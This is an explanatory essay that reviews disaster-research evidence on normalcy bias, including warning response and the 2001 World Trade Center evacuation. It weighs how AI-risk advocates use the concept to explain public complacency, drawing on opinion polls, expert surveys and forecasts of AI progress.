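# Normalcy bias as an explanation of complacency about AI risk

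## What disaster researchers mean by normalcy bias, and how good the evidence is

In disaster psychology, normalcy bias is the tendency to underestimate how likely a disaster is or how disruptive it would be. People who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe use the concept to explain why the public, officials and many researchers hear their warnings and carry on as before.

The usual definition comes from a 1994 account by two reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service, who had helped to coordinate care for victims of the Gulf War. Their main principle for treating people during and after a disaster was continuity: helpers should try to preserve or restore people's daily functioning, their relationships and their sense of their own past. They thought two misconceptions work against this and lead to bad decisions: normalcy bias and what they called abnormalcy bias,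 the tendency to underestimate people's ability to cope with a disaster. The first concerns the event and the second concerns the people caught in it, so the same official can order too few shelter beds because of normalcy bias and hold back a warning for fear of a stampede because of abnormalcy bias. Abnormalcy bias also differs from worst-case thinking, which means treating the worst imaginable outcome as if it were likely.

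Arguments about complacency often confuse normalcy bias with optimism bias and status quo bias. A resident of a riverside town who thinks the water will never reach it, because it never has, shows normalcy bias. A neighbour who expects a flood to ruin other people's houses but not their own shows optimism bias, the tendency to think bad events are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one. A householder who judges the flood risk accurately may still show it by keeping an old insurance policy when a better one is available at the same price.

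### From warning to action

Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on how people respond to warnings, a large field that goes back at least to the 1960s. Its most general finding, reported in the US National Academies' review *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), is that there is almost always a delay between receiving an alert and taking protective action.

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, describe the steps people go through during that delay. A person must first receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. Each of these steps can fail for reasons unrelated to bias. Before a tornado in Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but they didn't reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Many people who hear words such as "hypocenter" and "millirem" don't understand them. Natural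 signs also vary in how easy they are to recognize. A funnel cloud is unmistakable, but people easily misread the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and ionizing radiation gives no sign at all.

Something like normalcy bias enters the model at the next step, when the person asks whether the threat is real. Lindell and Perry cite research showing that people routinely try to keep defining their surroundings as "normal" despite evidence to the contrary. Studies of floods, volcanic eruptions, hurricanes, earthquakes, and chemical and nuclear accidents have found that the more firmly people believe in the threat, the more likely they are to respond.

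People who believe in the threat still have to judge whether it will harm them personally, think of possible responses, choose among them and decide whether to act now or later. Acting takes time and money that people would rather spend on something else, so they often wait until the threat seems close enough to justify the disruption. Many people who receive hurricane warnings leave at the last minute and fail to allow for the traffic and bad weather that will slow them down. Others never leave because they have no car or no safe place to go.

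If the answer at any of these points is unclear, the person looks for more information. Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for checking a warning with other people and sources before acting on it. The National Academies describe it as the process by which people come to understand a warning, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. It occurs regardless of the hazard, the technology that delivers the warning or who issues it. People start out believing they are safe, and through milling they come to believe they are personally at risk. They take longer still to leave because they are reluctant to go before gathering their children and, in many cases, their pets, and because packing and fuelling the car take time.

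Milling can be dangerous because, as Lindell and Perry note, people who receive an ambiguous warning may keep seeking and weighing information until it is too late to get away. But the model describes what people typically do, and few go through every step in order. A source with enough credibility or power can sometimes get people to immediately obey an order to leave, without explaining it.

People also act more quickly and appropriately when a warning tells them what to do, when to do it, which places are in danger, what the hazard is and what it can do, and who is issuing the message. Clear, specific, accurate and consistent wording also helps. The National Academies draw these findings from a 1990 review of warning research by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

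People delay more when a hazard has no known date. An earthquake forecast, for example, may be no more specific than a 67% chance of a damaging shock within 30 years, and a public-awareness campaign cannot supply a deadline. Lindell and Perry write that people in such cases tend to monitor the situation passively, and are likely to continue until a threat becomes imminent or the disaster arrives. People can do this even if they believe the forecast.

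### The World Trade Center in 2001

The best-documented case of delay is the evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2005) investigated. Its researchers drew names at random from the list of badge holders for the two towers and interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, 440 from the north tower and 363 from the south.

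The first aircraft hit the north tower at 8:46 a.m. On most floors of that tower, half the survivors had left their own floor within three minutes. On floors 77 to 91, just below the impact, the figure was five minutes. The commonest answer everywhere in the north tower was one minute or less, but a few people took more than half an hour, which pulled the average up to about six minutes. In the south tower, which the second aircraft hit 16 minutes later, the average was also about six minutes. Before leaving, people did the following:

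| Activity before leaving the floor | North tower | South tower |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered personal items | 46% | 57% |
| Helped others | 30% | 34% |
| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Talked on the telephone | 16% | 16% |
| Shut down computers | 6% | 7% |
| Continued working | 3% | 6% |

Some of the interviews fit normalcy bias very well. One survivor from a floor in the 60s of the north tower had heard that the building was safe, and went back to the fax machine to resend some documents. Someone in the south tower packed a bag, assuming they would go to the gym and then return to the office. Among north tower survivors, 41% said they thought their own lives were at risk when they first noticed something was wrong. This had risen to 52% by the time they left their floors, so nearly half set off without thinking they might die.

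Other results fit normalcy bias less well. In the north tower, the people who saw the most damage left later, whereas they should have left soonest if delay came mainly from failing to take the danger seriously. NIST suggests that fire, smoke, wreckage and injured colleagues may have held them up. In its statistical model for that tower, the main predictors of delay were the floor a person was on, signs such as smoke or damage, and seeking more information. Of the north tower survivors who sought information, 43% could not find what they wanted, and the damage had probably silenced the public address system. In the south tower the system worked. At 9:00 a.m., about three minutes before the second impact, an announcement instructed people to return to their offices, so anyone who then went back upstairs was following instructions.

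These figures cover only survivors. This matters most for the upper floors of the south tower, where nearly everyone who delayed died, so the recorded delays there are too short by an unknown amount. Survivors also had to reconstruct, well after the event, what they had thought and how many minutes had passed.

### Where the 70% and 80% figures come from

Popular accounts say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, repeats the figure. The usual citation is a 2013 Gizmodo article, *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, but the figure it gives is about 70%, with another 10–15% of people panicking and 10–15% acting sensibly. The article doesn't attribute any of these numbers to a particular study, though it lists two journals, a book and *Time* magazine as general sources at the end.

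Both numbers may come from *Survival Psychology*, a 1994 book by the psychologist John Leach. Robinson and Higgins (2012), in *When Disaster Strikes*, cite it for a three-way division of people in emergencies: 10–25% act promptly and effectively, about 65–80% are stunned and bewildered, and 10–15% do something seriously harmful, such as becoming hysterical. The middle range includes both 70% and 80%, and the smaller groups roughly match Gizmodo's, which suggests but does not prove that the numbers came from Leach. NIST's figure of 70% for north tower survivors who talked to others matches the headline figure more exactly, but it would not explain the rest of the division.

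Even if Leach's percentages are right, they count people who were stunned, which is different from normalcy bias. Normalcy bias is a mistake about how likely or serious an event is, whereas a stunned person has usually grasped that something terrible is happening but cannot produce a response. Leach's later work explains why. *Why people freeze in an emergency* (2004) used witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, and found that witnesses often reported victims freezing. Leach attributed this to limits on how fast people can process information as events unfold. *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency* (2005) proposed that time pressure inhibits the attention system that prepares responses to new situations. In his account, trained people can fall back on a response they prepared earlier, while untrained people do something habitual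 and unsuitable, or nothing at all. Disbelief plays no part in this explanation, which implies that practice would help more than persuasion.

The phrase "stunned and bewildered" has a longer history. The psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst estimated that most disaster victims were in this state. His *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster*, from 1951, divided people's reactions into periods of impact, recoil and post-traumatic adjustment. It describes reactions once disaster has struck, so it is a poor guide to how people treat a warning. Many disaster researchers also regard the helpless, passive survivor as a myth, along with mass panic and looting. The World Trade Center survivors, a third of whom helped someone else before leaving, do not look like a group in which two-thirds or more were dazed.

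One event did produce a figure close to 80%. According to Robinson and Higgins, 82% of those involved in a 1990 chemical fire at Ephrata, Pennsylvania, failed to evacuate, including some who were so close that they later found burn holes in their jackets. But that is the share of people who stayed put in a single fire, so it can't serve as a rate for disasters in general, and people stay put for more than one reason. Without a study that defines normalcy bias, measures it and counts the people who show it, neither percentage should be used as evidence.

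### Information, false alarms and hindsight

Some of the strongest doubts about normalcy bias come from disaster researchers. Lindell and Perry accept that people cling to the belief that their surroundings are normal, but they conclude from the literature that poor responses to disaster come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. In their account, panic is rare, and people often decide reflectively, weighing what they know about the threat, the possible responses and the sources advising them. For example, people who stay at home because a warning left out their street are reasoning correctly from inadequate information.

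The two views can be compared using research on milling. Gizmodo's article presents milling as a search for reassurance, in which people keep asking until someone tells them that everything is fine. If that fully explained milling, a more detailed warning should make little difference, since people would not want to hear it. *Milling and Public Warnings* (2018) reports a test of warning messages with different amounts of information, in which longer messages reduced people's inclination to search for confirmation. This favours Lindell and Perry, although the study measured what respondents intended to do, and people who face a real flood may behave differently.

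Experience with earlier alarms also makes it harder to call inaction biased. At Ephrata, workers stayed because previous incidents had led them to think the fire would not affect them. Robinson and Higgins class this as denial, but also grant that people who have lived through false alarms may conclude "quite rationally" that they need not act. The workers were wrong about the fire, but whether their reasoning was faulty depends on how good a guide the earlier incidents had been.

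Researchers disagree about how much false alarms weaken later responses. Mileti, who also worked on the NIST study, counted the "cry wolf" effect among the myths of public warning. In his view, people do respond after a false alarm, and a false alarm can even be useful if officials explain it. He blamed failures to respond on badly worded or badly delivered warnings, and made an exception only for sirens, which people ignore. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) qualifies this by saying that where a hazard has a high ratio of false alarms, warnings become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has researched the effect, gives a similar though more tentative reading of the literature in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The positions may be closer than they look, because an occasional false alarm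 that officials explain differs from a long run of them, and the UCL centre also recommends that agencies be open with the public to limit scepticism.

Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, goes further than any of these critics. He grants that the concept is central to disaster psychology and has helped researchers identify over-optimistic decisions. But he argues that the bias is not strong when people actually face an alert, and that it develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. Suppose a family hears a flood alert, telephones a relative, looks at the river and stays at home for an hour. Investigators will call that hour normalcy bias if the flood comes, but nobody will if the water stops short of the town, even though the family thought and did exactly the same things. Yamori also thinks the misconception affects practice, since he regards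 conventional disaster reduction as too dependent on supplying information, unlike Lindell and Perry, who want the information to be better.

His argument is theoretical, and it does not discredit all the evidence. Asking people about their beliefs while a threat is still present avoids much of the problem of hindsight. Toyama and Nagamine (2022) did this with 710 adults in Tokyo during the pandemic, in *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19?*, and concluded that a normality bias can be observed even in an event that lasts for months or years. The study is useful because most research on the bias concerns emergencies that last for minutes or days. Still, it is one internet survey in one city, and Toyama and Nagamine leave the causes of the bias and its longer-term effects to future research.

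Researchers have good evidence that people delay, check with others and start by believing they are safe, and even critics of the concept accept most of this. Whether one bias causes all three is disputed. A vague message, a missing child, an order to go back to the office or a history of false alarms can each delay someone as much as a mistaken belief that nothing will happen, and an observer who sees only the delay cannot tell which one caused it.

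## How AI-risk advocates use the idea to explain dismissal

Most people who first hear that AI could wipe out humanity respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief, according to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, which the group wrote to make campaigners more persuasive. AI-risk advocates, meaning people who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the world should do more to prevent it, explain this reaction in several ways. The explanation that borrows from disaster psychology has three steps:

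1. People judge how dangerous something is mainly from what they have lived through or can easily call to mind.
2. No AI catastrophe has happened, and nobody could ever remember human extinction, because it would leave nobody to remember it.
3. People would therefore feel safe about AI whether or not the danger were real.

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, give a cautious version of the first two steps. They write that the availability heuristic, the tendency to rely on whatever information comes readily to mind, might lead people to underestimate unprecedented global risks, since no one can recall an event that drove humanity extinct. They take the point from a 2008 review by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI-risk advocates. PauseAI says more bluntly that seeing is believing and that nobody will see an extinction until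 it is too late.

The second step contains two claims. No AI catastrophe has happened so far, though that could change. Nobody remembers an extinction either, but that would be true in any world with people in it, however dangerous. The step therefore works best for extinction. It works less well for smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands, because plenty of people would survive to remember one. A long run without disasters of that size would be some evidence about how likely they are.

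A variant of the argument attributes complacency to experience of small hazards rather than to a lack of any experience. Once a town has controlled its regular minor floods, people build on the flood plain as though the floods they remember were the largest possible, so a big flood does more damage. By this reasoning, living through minor AI failures would make people feel safer about major ones. PauseAI's version implies instead that people would take the danger more seriously if they could see some of it.

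### Three conclusions

Advocates can draw three conclusions from the argument. The first is that normalcy bias explains why people are calm about AI, which is a claim about psychology. The second is that this calm is not evidence of safety if people would be just as calm when AI was dangerous. The third is that the warnings are right, which is a claim about AI, although none of the argument's three steps concerns how AI works.

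In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment commentator Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off, yet similar estimates for AI have become a normal part of public debate. He attributes the difference to the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by the feelings it provokes. He deliberately leaves aside whether the estimates are reasonable.

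*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) comes closer to the second conclusion. People commonly dismiss AI catastrophe as too improbable or too distant to worry about. The paper responds that a danger can be real even if people struggle to imagine it. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. The paper's case for taking the warnings seriously rests instead on the many leading experts who signed a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

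PauseAI goes furthest, defining normalcy bias and then saying that it is "currently happening with AI". Normalcy bias involves underestimating a threat, so diagnosing it requires a judgment about how large the threat is. PauseAI makes that judgment elsewhere on the same page, where it says the correct explanation for the warnings is that AI is dangerous. Its diagnosis therefore assumes the danger rather than providing evidence for it.

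### PauseAI's disaster stories

PauseAI says that people in disasters often carry on, unlike the screaming crowds in disaster films. It repeats the unsupported 80% figure and mentions people who don't take shelter from a tornado, disregard government warnings, or kept shaking hands early in the Covid pandemic. It takes the example of the World Trade Center evacuation from Gizmodo's article, including a claim that around 1,000 people shut down computers or finished other office tasks. It also adopts Gizmodo's view of milling as a search for reassurance, which leaves out the other causes of delay that NIST found.

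Its other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had tried to stop the launch because he expected the seals to fail, and PauseAI says none of his managers wanted to believe it was possible. But the Boisjoly quote it includes, "We all knew if the seals failed the shuttle would blow up," suggests that everyone understood how bad a failure would be and that the dispute was over how likely it was. The managers may well have underestimated the odds, as normalcy bias would predict, but they also had a reason to want the seals to hold, because they had a launch to carry out.

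PauseAI treats normalcy bias as one of many explanations for why people dismiss AI risk. It suggests that the bias may come from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of meeting an idea that conflicts with one's beliefs. A warning of extinction conflicts with the beliefs that people can easily control technology, that smart people are in charge and that one's children will grow old. To escape the conflict, people look for other explanations of why scientists are worried, such as that they want attention or that big tech pays them. PauseAI also blames the happy endings of science fiction and people's wish not to think about death.

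Some of PauseAI's explanations don't involve bias, such as that the technical arguments are hard to follow. PauseAI also concedes that people have "tons of evidence for the contrary", since every past prediction of the end of the world has failed, and that people who feared earlier technologies were wrong. It asks campaigners to be patient with anyone who reasons this way, because such people "probably haven't been shown the same information". This is close to Lindell and Perry's emphasis on inadequate information.

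### The argument in academic work and on a podcast

Roy-Stang and Davies include normalcy bias in a survey with 20 main headings. Other headings include scope neglect, in which people's concern barely grows with the number of victims, and the bystander effect, in which witnesses to a problem are less likely to act because others are present. The survey takes the idea of normalcy bias from the 1994 account by the two Israeli officers and suggests ways it could apply to AI. People may expect no major disruption because they have never experienced any. They may fail to prepare for a scam in which a deepfake of a relative asks for help. The public may be slow to notice that a new AI system is unsafe. The survey also gives the example of expecting bad things to happen only to other people, which is usually defined as optimism bias.

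These are conjectures, and the evidence behind them comes from disasters. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments for some of the other biases, but none for normalcy bias. In the experiment for the bystander effect, they would survey people who see a high risk from AI and test whether those who think nobody else is acting are the least likely to act. They also point out that biases can inflate fear of AI. For example, someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger, and repeated headlines about extinction can make the claim seem true regardless of the evidence.

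In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to extract and classify what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI. Their results give some idea of how often prominent people argue this way. A revised version from September 2026 covers 493 episodes and sorts the pessimists' arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) into 32 types. Six speakers made the argument labelled "Complacency and denial delay AI safety", each in one chain of reasoning, which ties it for seventh by number of chains. Twelve speakers made the most common argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity.

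The complacency category covers a sequence of three claims. The first is that people don't viscerally grasp the danger and are complacent because there has been no past catastrophe. The second is that researchers and institutions find the risks unsettling, so they censor themselves, deny the risks or reason their way around them. The third is that development then continues without enough safeguards until few solutions remain. Only the first claim resembles normalcy bias. Language models also wrote this summary, so the count doesn't show that any of the six speakers used the term.

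In these arguments, unlike in PauseAI's, complacency is one of the causes of a future catastrophe, because people who see no danger take no precautions. Someone could accept that and still think the public's calm is reasonable, given what most people know. The optimists also used psychology to explain fear of AI. Two speakers traced it to fiction about robot takeovers and to people's habit of treating robots as human, and one to status anxiety among eminent men in science.

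### The public and the people building AI

AI-risk advocates say that people who know little about AI assume life will go on as before. PauseAI discusses AI researchers, who know a good deal about it, separately, saying that it is hard for people to admit their own work is dangerous. Its example is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who took a long time to accept the warnings. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, Bengio attributed this to ego and the need to feel good about one's work, which make it painful to admit that decades of research might endanger humanity. He thought he had not wanted to think about it too much.

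Bengio is describing motivated reasoning, in which what people want to be true affects what they conclude. Normalcy bias requires only that people lack experience of the danger. If motivated reasoning is the main cause of dismissal, dismissal should be strongest among people whose careers or fortunes depend on AI, whereas having a stake in AI should make little difference if the main cause is normalcy bias.

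Other advocates explain insiders' behaviour by what they stand to gain. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say that riches, possible glory and the satisfaction of solving very hard problems motivate researchers and investors. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the view that AI resembles earlier technologies, attributes that view's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, and its author admits to sharing the wish. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that developers may have another bias, the illusion of control, which may be stronger in those racing competitors to release a product.

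Some insiders have kept quiet simply because admitting worry could hurt their careers. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, whom PauseAI also quotes, said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Outsiders can't distinguish this silence from a lack of concern.

Others openly acknowledge the danger and keep building AI, so a belief that nothing will happen can't explain why they continue. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Elon Musk, whose own company develops AI, has put the risk as high as 20%.

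### How far AI resembles a flood or a fire

Normalcy bias applies to AI better than to most disasters in one respect, because people who rely on experience should do worst with a hazard that nobody has experienced. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. But the lack of precedent also makes it hard to show that people are underestimating the risk. A hydrologist can measure the error in a resident's guess about the river against a century of records. AI has no such records, so anyone who calls an estimate too low is comparing it with another estimate.

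Warnings about AI are also more disputed than flood warnings, which usually come from an agency whose forecasts few people contest. The public hears about AI from experts who contradict one another. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios. Newport (2026) disputes such warnings in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they also regard as transformative. They expect more continuity than the advocates do, but they give arguments for it, so they could be wrong without showing normalcy bias.

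Truong and colleagues found that speakers' reasons for disagreeing were often of this kind. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the points where each pair first diverged. About two-thirds of those points concerned causes or predictions. In one pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether past success with countermeasures is any guide to a danger that allows no second chance. LeCun reasons from the past, but he states the inference openly, so Yampolskiy can challenge it.

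Because experts disagree, the public's position is more like that of people in the south tower, who saw or heard of a disaster next door while an announcement told them to return to their offices. The lesson of September 11 is itself disputed. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) objects to officials who used the 25th anniversary to warn of an AI-driven "next 9/11". He argues that similar stories of technological doom helped distract the United States in the late 1990s from the growing threat of Islamic extremist terrorism. If he is right, the country was worried before the attacks, but partly about the wrong threats.

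The time available differs even more. People in the towers had minutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Someone who accepts that forecast can consistently go to work tomorrow, whereas it is hard to believe that your building is on fire and keep working. A better comparison is an earthquake forecast that gives odds over 30 years. Even people who believe such a forecast tend only to monitor the situation passively. Toyama and Nagamine found a normality bias in a slower event, the pandemic, but the pandemic was already under way when they asked people about it.

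People in a burning building can protect themselves by leaving, but the actions PauseAI suggests against AI risk can protect people only by changing what companies and governments do. It suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, giving money or joining a community. PauseAI admits that people who grasp the problem can feel as powerless as if they had been diagnosed with cancer. People who feel this way may believe the warning completely and still do nothing.

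Warnings work better when they tell people what to do, so Roy-Stang and Davies recommend prompt, repeated and unambiguous warnings about AI that include instructions. They say little about what an ordinary person should be told to do. Their more concrete proposals are emergency plans for organisations and advance commitments by AI companies on how they will respond if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability.

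For this reason Challenger is a closer parallel than the World Trade Center, at least for people in charge. The launch had a date, postponing it would have kept the crew safe, and Boisjoly was speaking to the people who could postpone it. Company executives and government ministers who can halt an AI project are in a similar position, but most of the public is not.

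## Whether public and expert opinion about AI fits the explanation

If normalcy bias is the main reason people dismiss warnings about AI, we would expect few people to say they are worried, and a warning to barely change people's minds. We would also expect their forecasts to underestimate change, and even those who say they are worried to do little about it.

Other explanations predict some of the same things. People may lack information, distrust whoever is warning them, feel powerless, or have a financial stake in AI. They may also have thought about the risk and judged it small.

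| Explanation | Stated concern | Effect of a warning | Forecasts of AI progress | Action by people who say they are worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | Low | Small | Too slow | Little |
| Missing information | Low among people who know little about AI | Large, especially for newcomers | Too slow among people who know little | Little until someone tells them what to do |
| Distrust of the messengers | Low among people who distrust them | Depends on who gives it | No prediction | Little if they also distrust those who could act |
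| Powerlessness | Can be high | Can be large | No prediction | Little |
| Financial interest | Low among people who profit from AI | Small for the same people | No clear prediction | Little among the same people |
| Considered judgement that the risk is small | Low | Small unless the argument is new | Can be accurate | No prediction |

The prediction about inaction is hard to reconcile with the definition of normalcy bias. Someone who says AI will probably kill everyone is not underestimating the danger, even if they do nothing about it. An advocate of the explanation who blames this person's inaction on normalcy bias has to argue that the person doesn't really believe what they say.

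### How worried people say they are

Many Americans say they are worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 about the increased use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% felt more concerned than excited, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who felt more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

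Concern about AI jumped as ChatGPT came into wide use and then hardly moved while the technology advanced, which partly fits the idea that people judge by experience. But people can be concerned about AI in daily life because of jobs or deepfakes, without thinking about catastrophe. They can also think AI is developing too quickly for the same reasons. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

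Answers about extinction vary much more from poll to poll. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, including 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain. The highest figure is 73%, the share of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

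Much of the gap between 27% and 73% probably comes from the wording. A person who puts the odds of extinction at 2% can be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten human survival, but would not call extinction likely. Timing may also matter, because the September polls followed a burst of warnings from insiders. One was Hubinger's estimate of over 10%. In another, reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

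People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Yet 61% of the same sample, Android Central reports, thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14% called both likely. Many respondents probably had not thought about the questions for long, though someone could consistently hold both views, for instance by expecting an AI less intelligent than humans to control nuclear weapons.

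Even the lowest of these figures counts against the claim that the public underrates the danger, at least if AI researchers set the standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. On one version of the question, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the mean was 16.2%. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated scenarios drawn from a list of 71, most of them about much smaller matters than extinction. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, perhaps because they understand AI better or because they have a professional stake in seeing it favorably.

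Researchers may have become more worried since then. A survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

If people are calm about AI because they lack information, those who know more should worry more. MarketingProfs reports that in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This fits Lindell and Perry's view that information matters more than bias, but the experts in Brauner and colleagues' study worried less than the public. These experts differ from the YouGov group, since people who have read a lot of warnings about AI may well say they know a great deal about it without having studied how it works.

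Normalcy bias also doesn't obviously explain the large gap between political parties, because neither Democrats nor Republicans have lived through an AI catastrophe. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap could reflect whom each party trusts, since President Trump was dismissing fears of extinction as a hoax at around that time, or it could reflect older disagreements about regulating business.

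Low concern does show up in people's priorities. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their top two issues. In a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy. SmarterArticles notes that AI was missing from the 16 domestic worries Gallup asked about in March 2026, but respondents could not choose a worry that Gallup had left off the list.

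### What a warning changes

On 11 March 2026, Harvard held a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measures how people there responded to the book's argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

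About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to impede them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoints.

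Most respondents (61%) chose the same range on the second survey as before, while 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who knew less about the subject raised their estimates more. Nine of the 15 who had heard a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs, though ten people are too few to establish a trend.

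Beliefs that resisted warnings would not have shifted this way, and the larger shifts among newcomers fit a lack of information. But if a lack of information had kept people calm, newcomers should also have started out calmer. They did not, since people's estimates before the event had no significant relationship with how much they had heard.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and people who assume that life will go on as before had little reason to come. The attendees' median answer at the start was 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%, although the questions differed somewhat. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a warning would change the views of someone who is calm about AI.

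The study also had no control group, such as a similar audience answering the same questions before and after a talk on something else. Without one, the effect of the arguments is hard to separate from the effect of answering twice, or from pressure to agree with a speaker one has just heard. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. The study also had no follow-up, so how long the higher estimates lasted is unknown. Soares, a co-author of the study and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was judging the effect of his own talk.

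National polls cover people who would never attend such an event, but they give a less direct test. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 36% in late 2024, and YouGov reported in 2025 that it had risen since March of that year. Public concern therefore isn't fixed, but the polls don't show whether warnings changed it.

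The warnings of September 2026 had no clear effect on some broader views. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. SmarterArticles says belief in extinction rose in September, but cites no earlier poll that asked POLITICO's question.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The prediction that people expect too little change fits the evidence much better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

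AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The AI company OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

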